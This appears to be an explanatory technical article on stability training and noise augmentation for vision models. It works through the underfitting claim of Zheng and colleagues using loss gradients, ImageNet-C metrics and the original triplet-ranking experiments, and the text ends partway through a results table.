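# Stability training and noise-augmented fine-tuning of vision models: does matching clean and noisy predictions avoid underfitting?

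## Noisy images, clean accuracy and underfitting

Stability training trains a neural network so that small distortions of an image, such as camera noise or compression, change the network's output as little as possible. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* as an alternative to the simpler method of noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images and trains on them with their true labels. Noise augmentation tends to make a network better on noisy images but can make it worse on clean ones. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learned its original task properly. Clean accuracy, the share of undistorted test images that a network classifies correctly, can also fall for several other reasons, each of which needs a different solution.

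### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier starts from a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, three per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes these through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

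$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A network with three classes, fox, dog and cat, might give a photograph of a fox the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If faint noise shifts the scores to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, the probabilities become 44%, 36% and 20%. The top answer is still fox, but its lead over dog has shrunk from more than 40 points to 8, and slightly stronger noise could reverse the order.

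Training needs a number for how wrong an output is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy between a target distribution $t$ and the output $p$:

$$H(t, p) = -\sum_i t_i \ln p_i$$

When the target is the true label, it assigns probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the network's probability for that class. For the fox, this loss is 0.41 on the clean image and 0.82 on the noisy one. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training images.

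Cross-entropy can also compare two outputs of the same network. So can the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $q$ lies from a distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p, q) - H(p, p)$$

With $p$ as the clean output for the fox and $q$ as the noisy one, the cross-entropy is 0.94 and the KL divergence is 0.11. The difference, 0.83, is the entropy of the clean output, which measures how undecided the network is about the clean image. If the two outputs matched exactly, the KL divergence would be zero, but the cross-entropy would still be 0.83. Neither calculation uses the label "fox", so stability training can compare a clean and a noisy image without using the label a second time.

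Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images, such as crops or mirror images, while keeping their labels. Noise augmentation usually adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation sigma, the noise level. A sigma of 0.1 typically shifts a value by about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale used in ordinary image files. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually for a short time, on new data or with a new loss.

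### Why small distortions change predictions

In a video example from Zheng and colleagues, a strong classifier of the time gave "fox" a probability of 27% on one frame and 63% on the next, although a viewer could not tell the frames apart. A system that accepts labels above 50% would detect a fox only in the second frame.

Everyday image processing routinely produces differences of this size. Sensors add random noise in low light, and the discrete nature of light adds shot noise. JPEG compression discards detail and leaves small artifacts. Most networks accept only one input size, so a thumbnail and its original both have to be rescaled, and the resulting pixels differ slightly, mostly along edges.

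None of this changes what the picture shows, but it does change the inputs to sums over many thousands of pixels. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but doesn't directly limit how fast the output can change between them. Networks also rely on some fragile features. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on compressed models that handle both images and text, cites earlier findings that networks rely heavily on texture, which makes them sensitive to the loss of fine detail under blur. It also cites work on CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on pairs of images and captions, which found that CLIP's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent images) bunch together as corruption gets more severe, and the differences between classes shrink.

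Large pretrained models lose less accuracy when images are distorted, but they still lose some. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a large CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 68.4% on clean images, 66.0% under Gaussian noise and 65.1% under JPEG compression, with the last two figures averaged over a range of strengths. A classifier built on DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images alone, fell from 86.6% to 85.7% under noise and 84.6% under compression. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered CLIP's accuracy by 9.4 points. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the embeddings of an image's distorted copies spread apart, which fits the idea that models lose accuracy when their outputs are unstable.

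The averages don't show how much the effect of noise depends on its severity. *SwordBench* (2026) breaks down CLIP's accuracy across five severity levels. Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy starting at the third level, and shot noise does so starting at the fourth.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Those severity levels come from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that most work on the subject uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set:

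- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

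$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a common reference network, has an error of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error is 80 for Gaussian noise, 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur.

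A network's mCE can fall without the network becoming more robust to corruption, because a network that makes fewer errors overall also makes fewer on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first to measure only the accuracy lost to corruption. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Evaluations of a method that may trade clean accuracy for robustness need to report clean error alongside mCE, because mCE can be low even when accuracy on clean images has dropped.

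*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the benchmark's paper, said that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions, because the aim was to test them on distortions they had not met. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers to declare it. It expressly allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, in which every random shift within a fixed range is equally likely.

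Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's test corruptions, so the usual noise augmentation breaks the rule against training on them. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) therefore reports results both for the whole benchmark and for the blur, weather and digital corruptions alone. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that dropping only the Gaussian test images would not be enough, because training on Gaussian noise can also affect results on the other kinds of noise.

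Nobody can really keep the test distortions out of training images scraped from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public web-scale dataset, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures similar to those in ImageNet-C. A good score from a model trained on such data may reflect exposure to similar distortions during training as much as general robustness.

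### What counts as underfitting

Underfitting is a failure to fit the training data. 1cademy's *Underfitting*, which summarizes a textbook account, lists the usual signs as high error on both the training and validation data, with only a small gap between the two. Common causes are a model that is too simple or has trained too briefly. IBM's *What is underfitting?* also lists too much regularization, which is anything that restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely. Noise augmentation is a form of regularization, so it is reasonable to suspect that it causes underfitting.

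Underfitting in noise augmentation can be measured by the clean training loss, the average cross-entropy on the original training images, computed without noise after training. A network underfits if this loss is clearly higher than that of the same network trained on clean images for the same time. The loss reported during noise-augmented training is unsuitable for this comparison because it is computed on noisy images, which are harder to classify, so it would be higher even if the network had learned the clean task perfectly.

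*Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) uses a looser test, acknowledging that the boundary of underfitting is hard to define. It counts a model as underfitting if the model performs better without dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random parts of a network during training. This rule may work well for dropout, but applied to noise augmentation, it would by definition count every network that lost clean accuracy as underfitting. Under a test based on training loss, which the paper also tracks, a network could lose clean accuracy without counting as underfitting.

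### Other ways to lose clean accuracy

Forgetting can happen only in fine-tuning, when further training overwrites part of what made the starting model perform well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 ImageNet images so that the embedding of a JPEG-compressed image would match that of the original. With no other term in the loss, the model became more robust, but its performance on clean images declined. Adding a term that kept its clean embeddings close to those of the starting model left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The fine-tuning used no labels, so a failure to fit labels cannot explain the decline.

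A network can also adapt to one noise level. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with Gaussian noise at a sigma of 0.05 on every image. Across test noise levels from 0 to 0.1, the loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the networks did worse on clean images than on images with close to the training noise. This can happen because the noisy training images all lie at nearly the same distance from their clean originals, and nothing in the training directly controls what the network does at shorter distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the total length of independent noise across them is almost always close to sigma times the square root of 3,072, here about 2.8. Clean accuracy was 95.1% with ordinary training and 92.5% with noise on every image. Networks trained with noise on only half the images,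 at a sigma of 0.1, reached 93.2%.

Having too few training images can reduce accuracy even when the network fits all of them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this for linear regression, and a small example shows how it happens. Suppose the target equals the first of two features, the second is irrelevant, and both are zero in every training example. A method that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data then gives both features a weight of 0. If we add one correctly labelled example in which both features, and therefore the target, equal 1, the smallest weights that fit are one half each. The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. Training error is zero before and after, but test error rises if the two features are uncorrelated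 in the test data and the mean square of the second is more than three times that of the first.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses worst-case distortions instead of random ones, added less clean error as the training set grew. This result does not establish the same for Gaussian noise, but the mechanism does not depend on how the extra examples are produced.

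The clean test score falls in all four cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The clean training loss distinguishes some of them, but both underfitting and adaptation to one noise level raise it. Separating those two requires measuring the loss at several noise levels.

| Cause | Clean training loss | Measurement that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | High | The loss is also high at the noise level used in training; a larger network or longer training brings it down |
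| Forgetting | Can be low on the fine-tuning images | Scores before and after fine-tuning, including on other datasets, beside a copy fine-tuned on clean images only |
| Adaptation to one noise level | High | The loss dips near the training noise level and rises towards zero noise |
| Too few training images | Low | A wide gap between clean training and test error, which narrows as the training set grows |

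The causes can also occur together, in which case the measurements show how much each contributes.

### The claim

Zheng and colleagues claimed that noise augmentation makes a network underfit its original task, and that matching its outputs on clean and noisy images avoids this. They supported the underfitting claim with a falling score on an image-ranking test, but did not report training loss alongside it. Hendrycks and Dietterich later repeated the claim in one line of the related-work section of their ImageNet-C paper, which brought it to a much wider readership.

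## How the stability loss works

Stability training does not compare the network's prediction on the noisy image with the true label, and Zheng and colleagues say this prevents underfitting. Whether it can depends on how the loss changes the network's weights. Much of that question can be answered with calculus, without an experiment, and the answer only partly supports the claim.

### One training step

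Each step starts with a clean image $x$ and its label. The training program adds Gaussian noise to make a copy, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, and passes both images through the same network with the same weights. Let $p$ be the softmax output for the clean image, $q$ the output for the noisy one, and $y$ the true label written as probabilities. The loss is

$$L = H(y, p) + \alpha\, D(p, q)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. $D$ is the stability loss, which measures the difference between the model's outputs for the clean and noisy images, and the stability weight $\alpha$ sets how much $D$ counts. The program then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and an optimizer uses it to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The program adds new noise each time it reuses an image.

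The stability loss uses the label only in $H(y, p)$, so it doesn't compare the noisy output with the label. Plain noise augmentation minimizes $H(y, q)$ and has no separate clean term. A mixed loss, $H(y, p) + \alpha H(y, q)$, keeps the clean term but also applies the label to the noisy copy. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) uses this mixed loss as its model of noise augmentation, then replaces the noisy term with a formula that avoids drawing many noisy copies.

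Running two images instead of one roughly doubles the computation in the forward pass. To limit this, Zheng and colleagues first trained their network on the clean loss alone, then added the stability loss and fine-tuned only the final fully connected layers. They reported that this performed as well as training the whole network with the stability loss from the start. They searched values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 and noise levels from 0.01 to 0.4.

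Later versions keep the same structure. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) draws a new noise level between zero and a maximum for each copy, so that the network does not adapt to a single level. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) applies the loss to other distortions, such as JPEG compression, and uses a symmetrized form for rotations. Some methods search for the most damaging distortion instead of drawing one at random.

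### Gradients on the noisy image

Logits are the scores that go into softmax. If the target distribution $t$ is fixed, the gradient of the cross-entropy $H(t, q)$ with respect to the noisy image's logits is $q - t$, the output minus the target. *STEPS* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, gives the same formula for the KL divergence.

Take an image whose correct class is the first of three. Suppose that the network's clean output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and its noisy output is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Noise augmentation uses the label as the target, so its gradient is

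$$q - y = (-0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$$

The stability loss uses the clean output as the target. Before multiplication by $\alpha$, its gradient is

$$q - p = (-0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$$

The optimizer moves against the gradient, so both methods raise the first logit and lower the other two. The stability loss has a gradient half as large, because its target gives the correct class a probability of 70% instead of 100%. The two gradients point in the same direction only because the noise in this example kept the probabilities of the second and third classes in their original ratio of two to one.

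A simple identity connects the two methods:

$$q - y = (q - p) + (p - y)$$

The difference $q - p$ is the effect of the noise, and $p - y$ is the network's error on the clean image. Noise augmentation corrects both on the noisy image, while stability training corrects only the effect of the noise and leaves the clean error to the clean loss. This is why noise augmentation seemed likely enough to cause underfitting. If a network gives the correct class of a clean image a probability of only 70%, noise augmentation still pushes that probability towards 100% on a noisy copy, which is harder to recognize. This may use up capacity that the network needs for clean images.

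The difference between the methods shrinks as the network learns an image. With a clean output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the same noisy output, the stability gradient is (−0.58, 0.39, 0.19), nearly the same as under noise augmentation. If the clean output matched the label exactly, the two gradients would be identical. Large networks often fit almost all of their training images with high confidence, so late in training the choice of target matters mainly for the few images they have not fitted.

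The stability loss also passes mistakes from the clean prediction to the noisy one. Suppose the clean output is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), so the network wrongly prefers the second class. The stability gradient on the noisy logits is now (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and a gradient descent step raises the wrong class's logit and lowers the right one's. Noise augmentation would still give (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Under stability training, the clean loss has to correct the clean prediction before the stability loss can move the noisy prediction toward the right class.

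### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Zheng and colleagues call their stability loss for classification a KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy between the clean and noisy outputs. Laermann and colleagues define theirs as the KL divergence, although their written-out formula has a stray minus sign. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also use the KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output, which accounts for 0.80 of the 0.99 in the example above.

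This difference has no effect if the program treats the clean output as a fixed target. The entropy is then a constant, and both forms have the same gradient, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) shows for language models. But the same network also produces the clean output, and an ordinary implementation would let the gradient flow through it as well. Zheng and colleagues describe a loss that uses both outputs and do not mention holding either of them fixed. In that case the stability loss also pushes directly on the clean logits, and the two forms push differently:

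| Term in the loss | Gradient on the clean logits | Gradient on the noisy logits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the clean image | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | none |
| Noise augmentation | none | (−0.60, 0.40, 0.20) |
| Stability loss, clean output fixed | none | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Stability loss, KL form, both outputs free | (0.26, −0.18, −0.09) | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) |
| Stability loss, cross-entropy form, both outputs free | (−0.05, −0.01, 0.06) | (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10) |

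The KL form pulls the clean output towards the noisy one. Here this lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which opposes the ordinary loss. With $\alpha = 1$, the two effects nearly cancel on the clean logits. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.14, their combined direct effect pushes the clean prediction away from the correct label. The noisy image can therefore interfere with learning the true label, even though the loss never compares the noisy output with that label.

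The cross-entropy form rewards confident clean predictions, including confident wrong ones, because for a given noisy output, $H(p, q)$ is lowest when the clean output puts all its probability on the class that the noisy output ranks first. If the noise is faint, $p$ and $q$ are almost equal and the KL part is close to zero. The entropy of $p$ then makes up nearly all of the loss that Zheng and colleagues printed, so the loss mostly penalizes undecided clean predictions.

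### Holding the clean output fixed

Programmers can block the gradient through the clean output with a single operation, usually called stop-gradient. The stability loss then moves the noisy output towards the clean one but does not directly change the clean output.

Stopping the gradient through the clean prediction is common practice in semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. *AlphaMatch* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2020) reports that the main methods do this because it works better in practice. It suggests that information then passes from the clean image to the altered one but not back, so the consistency loss interferes less with the loss on the labels, though it calls a full theoretical explanation an open question. One drawback is that the target changes with every step, so training no longer minimizes a fixed function and is not guaranteed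 to converge. Gong and colleagues saw one such method get much worse over long training runs with few labels.

*Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022) makes a bolder argument, that without stop-gradient the network collapses and produces poor results. For stability training this seems overstated. With the KL form, the direct push on the clean logits works out as exactly

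$$-\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) \delta z$$

where $\delta z$ is the change that the noise makes to the logits, and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Averaged over many draws of noise, the push depends only on the average change. If the logits are a linear function of the pixels, noise raises each logit as much as it lowers it, the average change is zero, and stopping the gradient makes no difference on average. It protects the clean output only where noise shifts the logits in a consistent direction, for example by steadily reducing the lead of the correct class.

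Stop-gradient also doesn't completely separate the clean and noisy outputs. The same weights produce both, so an update that changes the noisy output will usually change the clean one too. If the network gives the same output for every image, the stability gradient is zero with or without stop-gradient. The clean loss keeps the network away from that state.

### Small noise as a penalty on slopes

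For faint noise, a Taylor expansion shows what each method adds to the clean loss. Let $z(x)$ be the logits. Let $J$ be their Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that records how fast each logit changes with each pixel. Let $\Delta z_k$ be the sum of the second derivatives of logit $k$ over all pixels, which measures how strongly that logit curves around the image. Averaged over the noise, the change in the logits satisfies

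$$\mathbb{E}[\delta z_k] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \Delta z_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta z\, \delta z^{\top}] \approx \sigma^2 J J^{\top}$$

For a fixed target $t$, the cross-entropy on the noisy image is approximately

$$H(t, q) \approx H(t, p) + (p - t)^{\top} \delta z + \frac{1}{2}\, \delta z^{\top} \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) \delta z$$

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* that the matrix in the last term does not depend on the target. It is therefore the same whether the target is a true label or a clean output.

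If the target is the clean output, the middle term is zero. Subtracting the entropy leaves the KL form of the stability loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^{\top} \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) J\right)$$

If the target is the label, the middle term remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\, H(y, q) \approx H(y, p) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J^{\top} \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top}\right) J\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \Delta z_k$$

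Both methods therefore penalize the same trace, which measures how differently the logits respond to the pixels, with more weight on the classes to which the network assigns higher probability. The trace is zero if all the logits shift by the same amount, which would leave the softmax output unchanged. Noise augmentation adds a second term that weights the curvature of each logit by the clean error $p_k - y_k$.

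Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, did this kind of expansion for squared error and for networks whose outputs are separate yes-or-no probabilities. Bishop found the same two parts, a penalty on slopes and a curvature term that depends on the error, and argued that the curvature term can be ignored. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, training brings the outputs to within an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$ of the average label for each input. The curvature term multiplies this small average error by another factor of $\sigma^2$, which makes the term negligible.

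A network that underfits does not meet Bishop's condition, because it still makes sizeable errors on its training images. For such a network, the curvature term can stay large, and noise augmentation and stability training can have different effects. For a network that fits its data, the two methods add almost the same penalty when the noise is faint and $\alpha = 1$. The expansion is therefore consistent with the claim about underfitting, but it does not show that the curvature term causes underfitting. That term can be positive or negative, so it could help or hurt.

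Some evidence suggests that the slope penalty usually makes up the larger part of the noise's effect. Camuto and colleagues added noise to the input and hidden layers of small, fully connected networks and compared the slope penalty with the rest of the noise's effect. The penalty was larger from the start of training through the first 100 steps, both on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house prices. Networks trained with the penalty instead of noise also had similar test losses to those trained with noise throughout training. These experiments added noise to many layers at once, so they don't isolate the effect of noisy pixels.

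*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) gives a reason for caution. It studies small changes to a network's weights instead of image pixels, where there is the same kind of split into a slope part and an error-weighted curvature part. Researchers often drop the curvature part, but Dauphin and colleagues found that it can determine whether a penalty on the loss gradient helps. Without the penalty, networks built with GELU, a smooth activation function, and networks built with ReLU, which has a sharp corner, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The penalty raised accuracy with GELU and lowered it with ReLU.

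The corner in ReLU also matters for noisy images. A ReLU network is linear in the pixels within small regions and bends only at the borders between them. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the curvature term in the formula is zero too. But real noise can push an image across many borders, which may still shift the logits on average. The expansion describes very faint noise and becomes unreliable at the noise levels researchers often use.

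Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis derive the same slope penalty for their KL loss, with $\sigma^2/2$ replaced by $\sigma_{\max}^2/6$ because they average over noise levels from zero to $\sigma_{\max}$. They then equate the matrix inside the trace with the full second derivative of the classification loss, and conclude that their method minimizes the curvature of that loss. This leaves out the error-weighted term, so the equality is exact only where the network fits the label or where its logits are locally linear. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with their method did have smaller slopes and lower curvature than ordinarily trained networks, which is consistent with the general picture.

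### What alpha and the clean loss change

Leaving aside the entropy in the cross-entropy form, the three losses differ to this order only in how much weight they give each part:

| Loss | Clean loss | Slope penalty | Curvature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training, KL form | 1 | $\alpha$ | 0 |
| Noise augmentation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed loss | $1 + \alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |

In noise augmentation, the noise level alone sets the strength of the slope penalty. Stability training can also weaken the penalty by lowering $\alpha$, without changing the noise. Because the penalty grows with $\alpha \sigma^2$, stability training at noise level $\sigma$ has about the same slope penalty as noise augmentation at noise level $\sigma \sqrt{\alpha}$.

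For ImageNet classification, Zheng and colleagues single out $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.04$, which already improved accuracy on compressed images. By the formula, the slope penalty at these settings matches that of noise augmentation at a noise level of only 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Their evidence of underfitting came from noise augmentation at levels of 0.1 and 0.2, where the penalty would be at least 625 times as strong. The comparison is rough, because that evidence came from a ranking task with a different loss and noise of 0.1 is not faint. But no value of $\alpha$ in their search exceeded 1, so their stability penalty was never stronger than that of noise augmentation at the same noise level, and was usually much weaker. A weaker penalty should reduce clean accuracy less, whatever target the noisy images had.

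Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes this difference in strength. If the clean output is also held fixed, the two methods use identical error signals at any noise strength. Stability training sends $q - p$ back through the noisy image and $p - y$ back through the clean image, while noise augmentation sends both back through the noisy image. The methods then differ only in whether the network learns its original task on clean or noisy images.

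Keeping clean images in training can matter a great deal when the noise is strong, because a network trained only on very noisy images may adapt to the noise. Stability training includes the clean image in every step, but so does the mixed loss, which still uses true labels on the noisy copies. This advantage therefore doesn't depend on replacing the labels.

A fair test of the stability loss would compare it with the mixed loss at equal strength. A mixed loss that weights clean and noisy images equally has a slope penalty half as strong relative to its clean loss, so the matching stability weight is 0.5. The labelled-noise baseline of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis has no separate clean loss, so their comparison changes both the target and the share of clean images.

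### Constant outputs

If a network gives every image the same output, the KL form of the stability loss is exactly zero, however large $\alpha$ is, even though the network has learned nothing about the images. If all classes are equally common, the best constant output gives each class the same probability. Its clean loss is $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, or 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

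In the three-class example, the clean loss is 0.36 and the KL divergence is 0.18. A network with these averages would have a total loss of $0.36 + 0.18\alpha$, compared with $\ln 3 = 1.10$ for the constant output. Once $\alpha$ passes about 4, the constant output has a lower total loss than this network, even though it ignores the image.

The network can usually reach a lower total loss than a uniform output gives by keeping a little information about the class. A small step from the uniform output towards correct predictions lowers the clean loss in proportion to the size of the step, while the stability loss grows only with its square, so a small enough step always lowers the total. As $\alpha$ increases, the best step gets smaller and the outputs become less confident. The clean training loss rises towards $\ln K$, which is underfitting by definition, but it can rise a long way before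 many top predictions change. Accuracy falls once the remaining differences between outputs are too small or too crude to tell similar classes apart.

The cross-entropy form favors a different constant output. A uniform output has a stability loss of $\ln K$ because its entropy is high. Among constant outputs, the loss is zero only when the network assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, observed both patterns with a related loss, which compares each noisy output with the average over several noisy copies. With the KL form or a squared difference, large weights often pushed the predictions close to uniform. With the cross-entropy form and a weight of 40 on the MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy often fell to chance. These networks still received the highest possible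 robustness score for any input, because noise never changed their answer.

A network can reduce the slope penalty without flattening its output. If all the logits of a two-class network grow by the same factor, the penalty on an image rises until the network gives one class a probability of about 92%, then falls back towards zero as the network becomes certain. A network that has already learned its task can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, while a new network starts below that confidence level, where becoming more confident raises the penalty. This suggests that training on clean images first should be safer when $\alpha$ is large. Zheng et al. and Laermann et al. both trained in that order, but found that using the stability loss from the start gave similar results, so the order seems to have mattered little at the weights they tried.

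Clean accuracy can start to fall at weights far below those that cause collapse. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis varied the weight on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with noise levels of up to 0.2 and one noisy copy per image. They measured accuracy on clean images and on images with impulse, shot and speckle noise:

| Stability weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on noisy images |
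|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.8% | 30.6% |
| 0.02 | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.2% | 67.1% |
| 0.2 | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| 0.3 | 73.0% | 67.9% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the gain on noisy images came at the smallest weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 improved accuracy on noisy images by less than one point and lowered clean accuracy by more than one point. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed between 93.3% and 93.6% over the same range of weights, compared with 94.3% with ordinary training. The decline on CIFAR-100 could mean that the stability loss makes the network underfit the clean task. But Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis reported test accuracy, not clean training loss, so the decline could have other causes.

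## The 2016 experiments behind the underfitting claim

The original evidence for underfitting is also a test score. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to judge which images look alike, once without noise and twice with noise augmentation. The network trained without noise scored 7,312 on a ranking test. The score fell to 6,300 (14% lower) with a noise level of 0.1 and to 5,065 (31% lower) with 0.2. They published no other measurements of the effects of noise augmentation on a network.

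### The triplet task

The test comes from an earlier Google project on image search. A user who searches with a picture of a black car would usually rather see a dark grey car than a white one, but a classifier that labels all three "car" cannot make that distinction. Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Fine-grained Image Similarity with Deep Ranking*, therefore collected triplets of a query image and two candidates from the top 50 Google image results for 1,000 popular text queries. They showed each triplet to three raters and kept only those for which all three chose the same candidate as more similar to the query, about 14,000 in total.

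The network turns each image into an embedding, in this case a list of 64 numbers scaled so that the whole list has length 1. Two images count as similar if their embeddings lie close together. If $q$ is the query, $p$ the more similar candidate and $n$ the less similar one, the ordinary training loss is

$$L_0 = \max\bigl(0,\; g + D(f(q), f(p)) - D(f(q), f(n))\bigr)$$

where $f$ gives the embedding and $D$ the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once $n$ lies farther from the query than $p$ does by at least the margin $g$. Noise augmentation applies this loss to noisy triplets. Stability training applies it only to clean ones and adds a penalty on the distance between each image's embedding and that of its noisy copy.

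Wang and colleagues gathered about 14 million images from 100,000 searches. They labelled the training triplets using a weighted combination of 27 image measures, which they called a golden feature, rather than human raters, to decide which results of a search were alike. Zheng and colleagues used the same training data, so their networks learned from labels based on the golden feature, while the test measured agreement with people.

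### How the score is counted

For each query image, the evaluation ranks 1,000 images from the same text search by their distance from the query. A triplet counts only if at least one of its two candidates ranks in the top 30. The score is the number of counted triplets in the right order minus the number in the wrong order.

The network's own ranking thus affects which triplets count. A fall of 1,012 points could mean that 506 triplets went from right to wrong, that 1,012 correctly ordered triplets dropped out of the count, or a mix of the two. A network can also have higher accuracy but a lower score. The best network of Wang and colleagues ordered 85.7% of all triplets correctly, compared with 80.3% for the golden feature, but scored lower, at 7,004 against 7,165. Zheng and colleagues left out the percentage because they thought the score better matched how people judge search results.

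The losses under noise augmentation are far too large to be an artifact of how the scores are counted. In the 2014 experiments, an ImageNet classifier with no training in similarity scored 5,772, and single hand-designed features, such as colour histograms, scored between 2,735 and 3,556. At a noise level of 0.2, a network trained specifically for ranking did worse than this older classifier. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different networks, but the noise clearly hurt performance.

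### The training procedure

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the final fully connected layers with the stability loss, so the convolutional layers, which extract features from the pixels, did not change. Their grid search covered stability weights, noise levels and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1.

Freezing most of a network protects its clean performance whichever loss is used to fine-tune the rest. The final layers start from weights that already suit the clean task, and they can only recombine features from the frozen layers. In the standard design of Inception, the network that Zheng and colleagues used for ImageNet, the final classifier is a single layer.

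They do not say which layers they trained in the noise-augmentation runs. The results caption refers readers to the ranking section for details, but that section describes only the test triplets and the score. They also do not state the share of noisy images, the length of training, or whether the runs started from a trained network. If noise augmentation changed the whole network and stability training changed only its last layers, part of the score difference would come from how much of the network each method could change. They report that stability training worked equally well on the whole network, which counts against this explanation, but they give no figures.

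### Ranking after stability training

Stability training raised the ranking score on the original images and on all three kinds of distorted copy:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,312 | 7,368 | 56 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 | 74 |
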